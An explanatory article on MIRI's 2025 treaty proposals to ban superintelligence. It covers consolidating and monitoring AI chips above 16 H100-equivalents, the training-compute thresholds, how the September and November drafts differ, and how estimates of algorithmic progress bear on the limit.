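# Consolidating and monitoring AI chips under MIRI's 2025 proposal to ban superintelligence

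## The proposal and the terms it uses

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their plan, governments would gather powerful AI chips in places where observers from several countries could watch them, and nobody could hold more than a handful of these chips unmonitored. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. Soares is its president. They posted a draft treaty on the book's website with help from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which published its own, fuller agreement in November 2025.

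The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lays out the case for a ban in three premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan for preventing this is doomed. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must stop anyone, anywhere, from building such a system with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the November text), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also argue from a weaker premise. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and Scher and colleagues think even that risk would justify a halt.

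### Chips, computation and training

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw video-game images and later found well suited to the arithmetic of AI. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

The treaty texts use NVIDIA's H100 chip as their standard of comparison. It cost about $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay in the book's online supplement. Each chip draws roughly as much power as an average American home, and NVIDIA designed it for data centres, which can supply the electricity and remove the heat. The largest data centres of 2025 held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and training one of the most powerful models kept them running for months.

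The proposal uses two easily confused units of computation, FLOP and FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP is the total number of these operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the number that hardware performs per second. An H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (numbers stored as 16 binary digits). Running continuously at that speed, one H100 would take about 117 days to complete 10^22 FLOP, the lower of the proposal's two training thresholds.

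An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a faster chip counts as several and a slower one as a fraction. The texts also express this capacity as Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H100, that is 990 times 16, or 15,840. Multiplying by bit length keeps scores comparable between chips, since many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long.

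A set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity is a "covered chip cluster" if the chips are in the same building or work together over a fast network. NVIDIA sells H100s in servers of eight, so two servers are exactly at the limit, and adding a third in the same building creates a covered cluster. Consolidation means bringing these clusters into declared, monitored facilities.

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Post-training adjusts those parameters afterwards, for instance to make the model better at following instructions or writing code. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both treaty texts restrict training and leave room for inference on existing models, so a company could keep serving an old model from a monitored data centre but could not train a much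 larger one. Scher and colleagues say that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

### Why the proposal regulates hardware

MIRI's policy staff would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting computation instead, as "an available proxy". Computation requires chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

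Governments cannot control software the way they can control chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, describes software as "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes." Anyone can copy a trained model, and once a developer has released its parameters to the public, no government can recall them. The November text therefore does not ban the use of openly released models and restricts only large-scale post-training of them.

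Chips are also expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. A handful of companies dominate their production, so governments have few places to watch. The supplement adds that satellites can spot the biggest data centres by their size, heat and power lines. That argument is strongest for sites with 100,000 chips or more and barely applies to a room with 20, the proposal's threshold.

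Controlling hardware also becomes less effective if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a cluster too small to worry about today may become a concern later. For this reason, the designers of the chip rules don't consider them sufficient alone, and both treaty texts also ban research into more efficient AI methods.

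### From a magazine article to a treaty text

The idea predates the book. Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine in March 2023, called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and training runs. It proposed capping the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and lowering the cap as training methods improved. It had one short sentence on chips: "Track all GPUs sold." The article drew most attention for Yudkowsky's statement that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

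The 2025 texts are milder on chips in at least two ways. They let large clusters keep operating under monitoring, and they do not require every chip already sold to be registered. Under the November agreement, governments would track all new AI chips from the factory onwards but make only "reasonable efforts" to notice when loose older chips accumulate.

Three documents now set out the proposal, and they differ in detail and in standing. The book suggests a limit of about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. A question-and-answer page on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website restates this as "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs" and notes that nine would cost at least $270,000. The page defends a low limit on the grounds that "Erring too high means everyone dies," whereas too strict a limit hampers a few people's interesting projects.

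*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September draft, appeared on the same website. It raises the limit to 16 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote, this is twice the book's "clearly-safe" figure but "likely still safe for some time yet". The November agreement keeps the limit of 16 and most of the September wording, but changes who is in charge.

| | September draft | November agreement |
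|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster | 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity | The same, with an added cap on chip memory (1,280 GB, the total of 16 H100s) |
| Speed of one H100-equivalent | 990 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
| Technical agency | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
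| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) |

None of the three is an official negotiating text. In the September draft, the writers say they "are not policymakers" and lack expertise in international law, and they ask readers to treat the numbers "only as guesses". Scher and colleagues repeat the warning about the numbers and add that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They offer their agreement as an illustration and expect that governments would spread its contents over several treaties. The exact figure of 16 therefore deserves less weight than the idea of a limit far below the size of a commercial data centre.

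### Who would run it, and the two training thresholds

The International Superintelligence Agency of the September draft resembles existing arms-control bodies. It would answer to a conference in which every member state has one vote, and its own staff would inspect the declared facilities. The Coalition Technical Body would have a more modest role, coordinating the monitoring while member states did much of the work themselves. The United States and China would each run independent checks on the other. The phrase "observers from several governments" thus covers both an arrangement close to a world agency and one that would begin as a bargain between two rivals. Scher and colleagues defend their version by arguing that these two countries lead in AI and that no agreement would work without them.

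Both texts regulate training runs according to their total computation. Below 10^22 FLOP, which the November agreement calls the Monitored Threshold, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and accept monitoring. In the September version, the run counts as approved if the agency neither objects nor asks for more time within 30 days. The November version requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the site. Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, training is illegal, although the agency could grant exceptions for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

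The upper threshold would immediately have ruled out training runs as large as some that developers had already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. They set the limit this low to leave a margin for better algorithms.

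The chip limit and the training thresholds support each other. Capping the speed of unmonitored hardware makes a forbidden training run on it impractically slow, so inspectors can concentrate on the larger clusters. In an emergency, the head of either agency could immediately change the thresholds or the size that defines a covered cluster, for up to 30 days, before the Executive Council had to decide.

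### What the limit does not cover

A single gaming computer is well below the chip limit, though readers sometimes take the limit for a rule about such machines. The online supplement adds to the confusion by describing AI chips as "tens to thousands of times" better at AI work than standard computers. That comparison is with ordinary central processors, but a gaming computer does its heavy arithmetic on a graphics card, which is much closer to an H100. In a later summary, MIRI gives the more useful estimate that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. On that estimate, it would take roughly 50 to 160 ordinary PCs, in one place or linked by a fast network, to exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

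Gaming cards still have no blanket exemption. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and both texts leave the precise definition to a future annex. The November agreement therefore covers any set of chips that could be configured to train or run AI and whose combined capacity exceeds the limit. That limit is high enough to leave out households. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Academics and small companies are closest to the limit, and the book's lower figure of eight would affect more of them.

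The 16-chip limit applies only to unmonitored chips, so a second misreading is that nobody could own more than 16. Under the November agreement, owners keep their chips, and a large data centre may stay where it is, in private hands, if it accepts monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do with rented computers.

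Some of the confusion comes from the proposal's advocates. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) summarised the draft in one sentence, in which all the expensive specialised chips "would be collected in a limited number of datacenters" and used only under international supervision. This is stricter than either treaty text, since both allow small sets of chips to remain outside the declared facilities. Both texts do prohibit ownership for countries that refuse to join, which could not own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

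## What the treaty text requires of chip owners

Article V of both treaty texts, "Chip Consolidation", sets out what MIRI would require of chip owners. It has seven paragraphs and depends on definitions in Article II. The wording can't establish whether owners would comply, or whether inspectors would notice if they didn't.

Both texts bind governments, which would then need to pass laws to bind chip owners. Scher and colleagues point to American precedents. Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. National laws would likewise set the forms, fines and filing dates for chip owners, and these could differ between countries.

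### Which sets of chips count

An inspector would decide whether a set of chips is a covered chip cluster by adding up their TPP scores and comparing the total with 253,440, the combined score of 16 H100s. Article II's examples of covered clusters include 32 Google TPU v6e chips, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 (one cabinet with 72 GPUs) and every supercomputer.

Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, are networked to work on the same jobs, or are in machines whose connections to each other carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Speed matters because machines that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. Copying the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes about 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second and nearly 19 minutes over a one-gigabit home connection. Scher and colleagues chose a figure above the speed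 of internet connections outside data centres so that home users would not cross it by accident. But the limit applies to the sum of all links between machines, so three ordinary 10-gigabit office links exceed it.

None of these tests depends on who owns the chips. A commercial data centre that rents space to three customers, each with one eight-chip server, has a covered cluster although no customer is over the limit. On a literal reading, a student residence with 160 gaming PCs might also qualify, though the promised annex defining AI chips would presumably exclude it. But a company could keep 12 H100s in each of ten cities without declaring any of them, if the sites were not networked to work together. The short summary by Scher and colleagues describes the limit as one on "any one unmonitored facility", which fits this reading.

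Article V also doesn't cover sets of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, such as two standard eight-chip H100 servers. Paragraph 1 applies to sets above 16, while paragraph 2 lets sets below 16 stay outside declared facilities. A court would probably follow the definition in Article II and allow sets of exactly 16, but the drafters could remove the doubt by changing a few words.

MIRI has changed the threshold before. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher put it at eight H100-equivalents. The draft published a month later doubled it to 16. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added the memory limit to the definition on 9 April 2026.

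### Declaring, moving and scrapping chips

Under paragraph 1, every covered cluster must be in a facility that the government has declared to the Coalition Technical Body and that inspectors can visit. As a guide, an inspection team should be able to reach the facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Governments may not spread their chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and they must move them into fewer sites if the Body asks. Owners may therefore have to move their chips out of a site that originally qualified.

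Paragraph 5 requires each government to submit a list of its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and to update it at least every 90 days. The list must give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Arms-control treaties have used such inventories for a century. The naval powers exchanged lists of capital ships under the Washington Treaty of 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991. Those governments were listing their own property, but private companies do most AI work, as Scher noted in the talk, so governments would depend on what owners told them.

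Under paragraph 6, moving chips requires at least 14 days' notice, whether within a country or across a border. For international shipments, both governments must agree with the agency on the route, custody and receipt. In a safety or security emergency, an owner may move the chips first, and the government reports the move as soon as practicable.

The paragraph sets no minimum size, so as written it applies even to a laboratory that returns one faulty H100 to the manufacturer. That is very unlikely to be the intention, because the commentary on the same article rejects registering every loose chip and every sale. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, asks governments only to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Limiting the notice rule to covered clusters, or to shipments above some size, would make it consistent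 with the commentary.

A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency has arranged for its certified destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and they need express permission to salvage or resell the parts. The treaty text leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex. Counting broken chips as working ones prevents owners from evading the treaty by declaring chips broken, then having them repaired and installing them elsewhere.

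Chips outside covered clusters may remain where they are if their owners do not combine or network them into a covered cluster, rotate them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Paragraph 3 adds that nobody may break up an existing cluster to bring it below the limit. A firm that divides a cluster of 24 H100s equally between two unconnected offices is therefore breaking the rules, even though a firm that has always had 12 in each office is not. An inspector would need purchase and delivery records to tell the two apart, and paragraph 4 allows the agency to demand chain-of-custody records for transfers.

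### Changes between September and November

Most of Article V is the same in both drafts. The differences concern who receives the information and who can refuse permission.

The September draft requires that the International Superintelligence Agency be able to observe a transfer of chips, while the November draft requires the Coalition Technical Body to approve it. Since the United States and China can each veto the Technical Body's decisions, either could stop a company in France from moving its chips to another French data centre. The practical change may be smaller than it appears, because Article VI of both drafts already requires authorisation for sales and transfers of AI chips, with a presumption that the agency will approve those within or between member states.

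The rules for inspecting suspected undeclared sites changed more. Under the September draft, a majority of the 15-seat Executive Council could order an inspection, so no single country could prevent it. The November version requires consensus on a council that starts with only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The November version partly makes up for this by having the two countries also check on each other independently, which they would do using their intelligence services.

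The November text also requires the Coalition Technical Body to pass everything it receives, explicitly including registers, to the United States and China without filtering it. Both governments would therefore receive a South Korean company's chip locations and serial numbers. The September draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has no such requirement. The November text also adds remote deactivation to the methods inspectors may use, which would let the Executive Council switch off chips when it cannot verify compliance.

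### Who keeps the chips, and who pays

Owners keep legal title to their chips under both drafts. Under Appendix D of the November agreement, what happens to the hardware depends mainly on the size of the cluster. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if their operators install monitoring equipment and physical security against tampering and theft. If a site can't be made secure, its chips must move. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents must move into a manageable number of secured facilities. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that this is not overly onerous, since owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers do.

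The comparison with cloud customers is fair for many users but weak for others. A group may have bought its own servers because it works with confidential medical records or wanted to experiment on the hardware. Another difference is that cloud customers chose to rent.

The appendix does not specify what happens to clusters equivalent to between 1,000 and 10,000 H100s. Its timetable puts them under monitoring by day 10 and orders only smaller clusters to relocate, which suggests that most could stay. But the appendix provides for conversion into a monitored facility only at larger sites. A company with 5,000 H100s, worth about $150 million, could not tell from the text whether to prepare for inspections or for the removal of its chips.

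Legal ownership also gives less protection than usual. Owners may use their chips only for permitted activities, and if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must turn them off. A country that violates the agreement may have to give up AI hardware, including hardware owned by companies that had no part in the violation.

Article V does not require anyone to pay for consolidating or monitoring chips, but Appendix D says that governments "may offer compensation" and describes two kinds of programme. A government could buy chips and place them in monitored facilities. Owners could also keep control of their chips and house them in these facilities in return for incentives such as subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

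For the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment then requires the government to pay just compensation. Eminent domain suits compulsory purchase, but it is less clear how it would apply to an owner who still has title to the chips and can no longer keep them on the premises or train large models on them. A court would have to decide whether the government had taken anything. The amounts at stake could be large, since a chip bought to train frontier models may be worth much less when it can only run old ones. Owners in other countries would depend on their national law.

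### The timetable

Appendix D brings clusters under monitoring in stages, starting with the largest. A few very large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so this order secures most of the capacity quickly. The table also includes the deadline from Article V.

| Deadline | Clusters, in H100-equivalents | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | Authorities have identified the sites and started monitoring, usually without moving the chips |
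| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Authorities have located these clusters and begun monitoring them |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | All are under monitoring, and clusters below 1,000 are moving to secured facilities |
| Day 120 (Article V) | Above 16 | Governments have located, registered and consolidated every covered cluster |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | Authorities have finished tracking the smallest covered clusters |

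The last two rows conflict. Article V gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster and place it in a declared facility, while the appendix gives them two years for clusters between 16 and 100. One way to reconcile them is to read the two years as time for finding owners who failed to report. All owners of covered clusters must report to their national authorities on day 1, and under the appendix's schedule all the reports should be in by day 100. Even so, a government following that schedule could be in breach of Article V for about 20 months.

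Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that consolidation could take longer than finding the chips because the receiving data centres may need to build more space. Article V makes no allowance for construction. The commentary also describes a slower, staged alternative, in which sites above 100,000 have ten days and those above 10,000 have another thirty. But they note that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips before their deadline.

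Starting on day 1 also assumes much earlier work, so the 120 days are better understood as the end of a longer process. Before the agreement takes effect, governments should already be monitoring clusters of more than 1,000 chips, preparing buildings for relocated chips and training staff.

### A university department and a large data centre

A university department with 40 H100s in one machine room, for example, would have five eight-chip servers costing about $1.25 million in total at 2025 prices. It would be well above the limit and would have to report its chips on day 1. Its government would then enter them in the register, along with their serial numbers and networking equipment, and update the entry every 90 days.

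Because the department has fewer than 1,000 chips, it must also send its servers to a larger facility. It can't avoid this by dividing them between three buildings, because the treaty has a rule against breaking up clusters. Read strictly, the same rule prevents the sensible compromise of keeping two servers on campus and sending the other three away. The move needs 14 days' notice and the agency's approval, and international inspectors may travel with the shipment.

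Once the chips have moved, the researchers log in remotely. They can still train models below the Monitored Threshold without approval, but 40 H100s running continuously at their rated speed would reach that threshold in just under three days. The treaty text does not say who pays for the space and electricity at the new site.

Suppose instead that the 40 chips had always been in five different buildings, eight in each. If the campus network carries more than 25 gigabits per second between them, the chips form a covered cluster and the university must move all five servers to a monitored facility. If the links are slower and no one runs joint jobs on the chips, they count as five small sets and the university may keep them all. Two universities with identical chips could face different rules because one has a faster network.

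A company with 100,000 H100s at a single site has about $3 billion of chips and much less to move. On day 1 it reports the site, and national and international personnel arrive to make sure no chips leave. The company can keep serving existing models to customers while it installs cameras and other monitoring equipment. Inspectors would have to watch such a site continuously, because at full speed it could exceed the training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

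The company's burden is mostly administrative. If, for illustration, one chip in a hundred failed each year, the company would have to store, account for and destroy about 20 chips a week under supervision, and it would need approval for each shipment of replacements. It might also have to rearrange its buildings, because paragraph 1 says governments should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. The commentary acknowledges that this separation may not be worth the trouble.

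It is unclear whether the site could stay near a city. The commentary on Article V deliberately omits any requirement that data centres be away from population centres, on the grounds that governments could probably shut them down without much collateral damage. But Appendix D says some large sites may eventually have to move away from population centres.

### Why MIRI wants the chips in fewer places

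Moving the department's servers makes sense only if inspectors need to be near them, and MIRI's staff think they do, at least for now. Current chips have too few security features to report reliably on their own use, and owners could decline a software update that added them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore calls consolidation the only feasible option at present, short of destroying all existing chips. Inspectors can watch a few dozen large sites around the clock, or confirm that the chips there are off, but they couldn't do this for thousands of server rooms.

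Consolidated chips are also easier to put out of action. The September commentary says governments could more easily "destroy" them if a country persisted in violating the treaty, and the November version changed the word to "disable". Scher and colleagues expect this vulnerability to deter violations, because a government is less likely to start a forbidden project if others can end it quickly.

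MIRI also hopes to limit what it calls breakout potential, the ability of a party to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene, but its argument here is less convincing. Gathering chips into large, well-connected data centres gives the host government the hardware it would need for a forbidden training run. If it expelled the inspectors, it could start at once, whereas a government with scattered chips would first have to collect them. Consolidation gives other countries earlier warning and a clearer target, but this helps only if they act in time.

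Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in existence may make breakout time too short. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen it to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable and because they think governments can verify how the chips are used. The case for consolidation therefore depends heavily on monitoring and on other states' willingness to respond.

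### When a state withdraws

Article XV lets a country leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording also used in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the notice period, the country must move all covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory to approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. The September version of the text has the International Superintelligence Agency oversee this and approve the destination, while the November version gives both tasks to the Executive Council.

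The rule applies equally to private hardware. A company could lose a $3 billion data centre because its government left the treaty, and Article XV does not mention compensation. It is unclear whether the rule covers small sets of chips, since the article lists only covered clusters and other assets that could enable superintelligence. Article I bars non-members from owning potentially dangerous AI chips but doesn't specify whether 16 H100s would qualify.

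Scher and colleagues say that these duties go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They also point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. A government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to spend its last year as a member dismantling what it needs to build it. If the United States or China withdrew, it could apparently also veto decisions about where its own chips went, because the council decides by consensus. Other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware.

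The November commentary lists stronger safeguards that the drafters left out. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently, or new chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. Countries could also place their most important data centres in a third country, which could confiscate the chips if the owner's government withdrew from the treaty.

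## The calculation behind a limit of eight or sixteen chips

The limit on unmonitored chips depends on how long a small cluster would take to complete a forbidden training run. The arithmetic is simple, but the assumptions are hard to get right, especially how much computation a dangerous model would need and how quickly that amount is falling.

### From a threshold to a training time

The formula is:

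*Training time = FLOP threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or each other.

Scher and colleagues assume 16 H100s working on 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its peak is roughly 1,980 trillion FLOP/s. Sixteen of them at half speed perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which is 100 times higher, takes 730 days, or two years.

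The same calculation for other cluster sizes gives these times:

| Number of H100s | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training banned above this) | 10^24 FLOP (all training banned above this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 11.7 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

At 30 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would need 12 days to reach the lower threshold and more than three years to reach the upper one. Errors of this size matter little compared with the gap between 16 chips and a commercial data centre, which could finish the forbidden run in about a day. A developer cannot get round the thresholds by using less precise numbers, because the treaty definition counts every 8-bit operation in full.

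A two-year run would be "unprecedentedly long and might be detected", according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It would also be a poor strategy while algorithms keep improving. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer who waits a year and then trains for one year gets a better model than one who starts at once and trains for two. A successful ban on algorithm research would remove that reason to wait, and MIRI expects the halt may have to last decades. In ten years, 16 H100s could in principle perform 5 × 10^24 operations, though AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years.

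### Why eight or sixteen

Halving the number of chips doubles the time, so the forbidden run would take four years at the book's limit of eight chips and two years at the treaty texts' limit of 16. Either limit would make the run impractical, but so would 12 or 20, so the formula gives no particular reason to choose eight or 16.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce. They expect governments could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They say the Coalition Technical Body might still need to reduce the limit to eight. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find even clusters of 16.

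The calculation also can't show that 10^24 FLOP is a safe limit. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation used in training and how well a model predicts text. But these laws don't predict what the model will be able to do in the world, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore describes its thresholds as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms that exist when the agreement begins. It also gambles that 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold, would not be enough even with algorithms that somebody had developed illegally.

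Experience gives some support to both bets. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have appeared harmless so far. The largest known training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the Strict Threshold, and MIRI believed that year's frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Sixteen H100s would need about 1,000 years for a run of that size, so the limit had a wide margin with the algorithms of 2025.

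### One newer server is over the limit

Because the texts set the limit in H100-equivalents, the number of physical chips it allows falls as chips get faster. For example, NVIDIA advertises its DGX B200 server, which has eight GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, at 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. The treaty definition excludes sparsity, which halves the speed to 36,000 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by eight bits gives a TPP of 288,000, above the limit of 253,440.

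One such server is therefore equivalent to 18.2 H100s and is a covered chip cluster by itself. Seven of its GPUs would be equivalent to 15.9 H100s, just under the limit. A laboratory that replaced two eight-chip H100 servers with a single B200 server would go from exactly at the limit to above it, and would have to declare the new server. The GB200 NVL72 cabinet is more than ten times the limit.

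The conversion keeps training times roughly constant. At 50 percent utilisation, the B200 server would reach 10^22 FLOP in 6.4 days and 10^24 FLOP in about 21 months. Faster hardware therefore makes the phrase "16 chips" misleading but does not weaken the limit much. The limit is not adjusted for better algorithms.

### How better algorithms shrink the limit

If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would have to shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three to give the same protection. A single consumer PC, with a third to a tenth of an H100's capacity, would exceed the limit after three and a half to five years. At that rate, the difference between the book's limit and the treaty texts' limit equals less than eight months of progress.

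*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the same trend with a model that required 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and would have required only about 1,000 two years later. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, so they left out gains from post-training.

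Several later estimates are higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher examined models released between 2023 and 2025 and tracked the least training computation any of them had used to reach each score on an index of ten benchmarks. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Taking other research into account, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold.

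*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends, gives a best guess for algorithmic progress of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 50-fold. A direct comparison of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gave a median of about tenfold, but its results ranged from twofold to 400-fold and the researchers considered the method "quite unreliable". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, between threefold and fourfold, including one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

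This table shows what the 16-chip limit would have to become at different rates of progress:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 H100-equivalents | 4 | 2 |
| Threefold (the treaty team's assumption) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Twentyfold (Scher's expectation) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

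The higher rates are uncertain. Scher's results for individual benchmark scores ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high average. When Scher excluded them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold was too low, but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks.

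These estimates also measure something slightly different from what is needed to set the treaty's chip limit. Scher studied catch-up, or how little compute a developer needs to match an ability that some model already has. Part of the reduction in compute comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Distillation can bring the best existing abilities to a small cluster, but it doesn't help much with abilities that no model has yet, so its gains would be limited if governments stopped frontier training.

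Efficiency gains may also be smaller for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation: the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. On this account, much of the measured progress came from building bigger models, and a cap on training would slow it. But the largest experiments used 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about runs near the treaty's thresholds are extrapolated from much smaller ones.

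The evidence doesn't settle whether the right rate is threefold or 20-fold a year, but it suggests that the limit can't stay at 16 chips for long if research continues. Even halving every year would reduce it to two chips within three years.

### Why the proposal restricts research

Article VIII of both treaty texts therefore aims to stop the progress itself by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better chips. The treaty's agency would class restricted research as either "controlled", which governments would monitor, or "banned", which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. The September draft covers any improvement in the efficiency of frontier methods and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The November version covers only work that would materially advance towards superintelligence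 or undermine verification, and it exempts applications such as medical diagnosis.

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery during a halt, or a new approach to AI that needs far less computation than current methods, could make existing small clusters dangerous with little warning.

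For training runs between the two thresholds, the November agreement adds a whitelist of approved techniques. Inspectors would check the code before the run and refuse permission if it used an unlisted method. The check would also help them notice illegal research, because a new method in the code would be evidence that somebody had developed it. They would not see runs below 10^22 FLOP, where researchers could test new ideas on a small scale.

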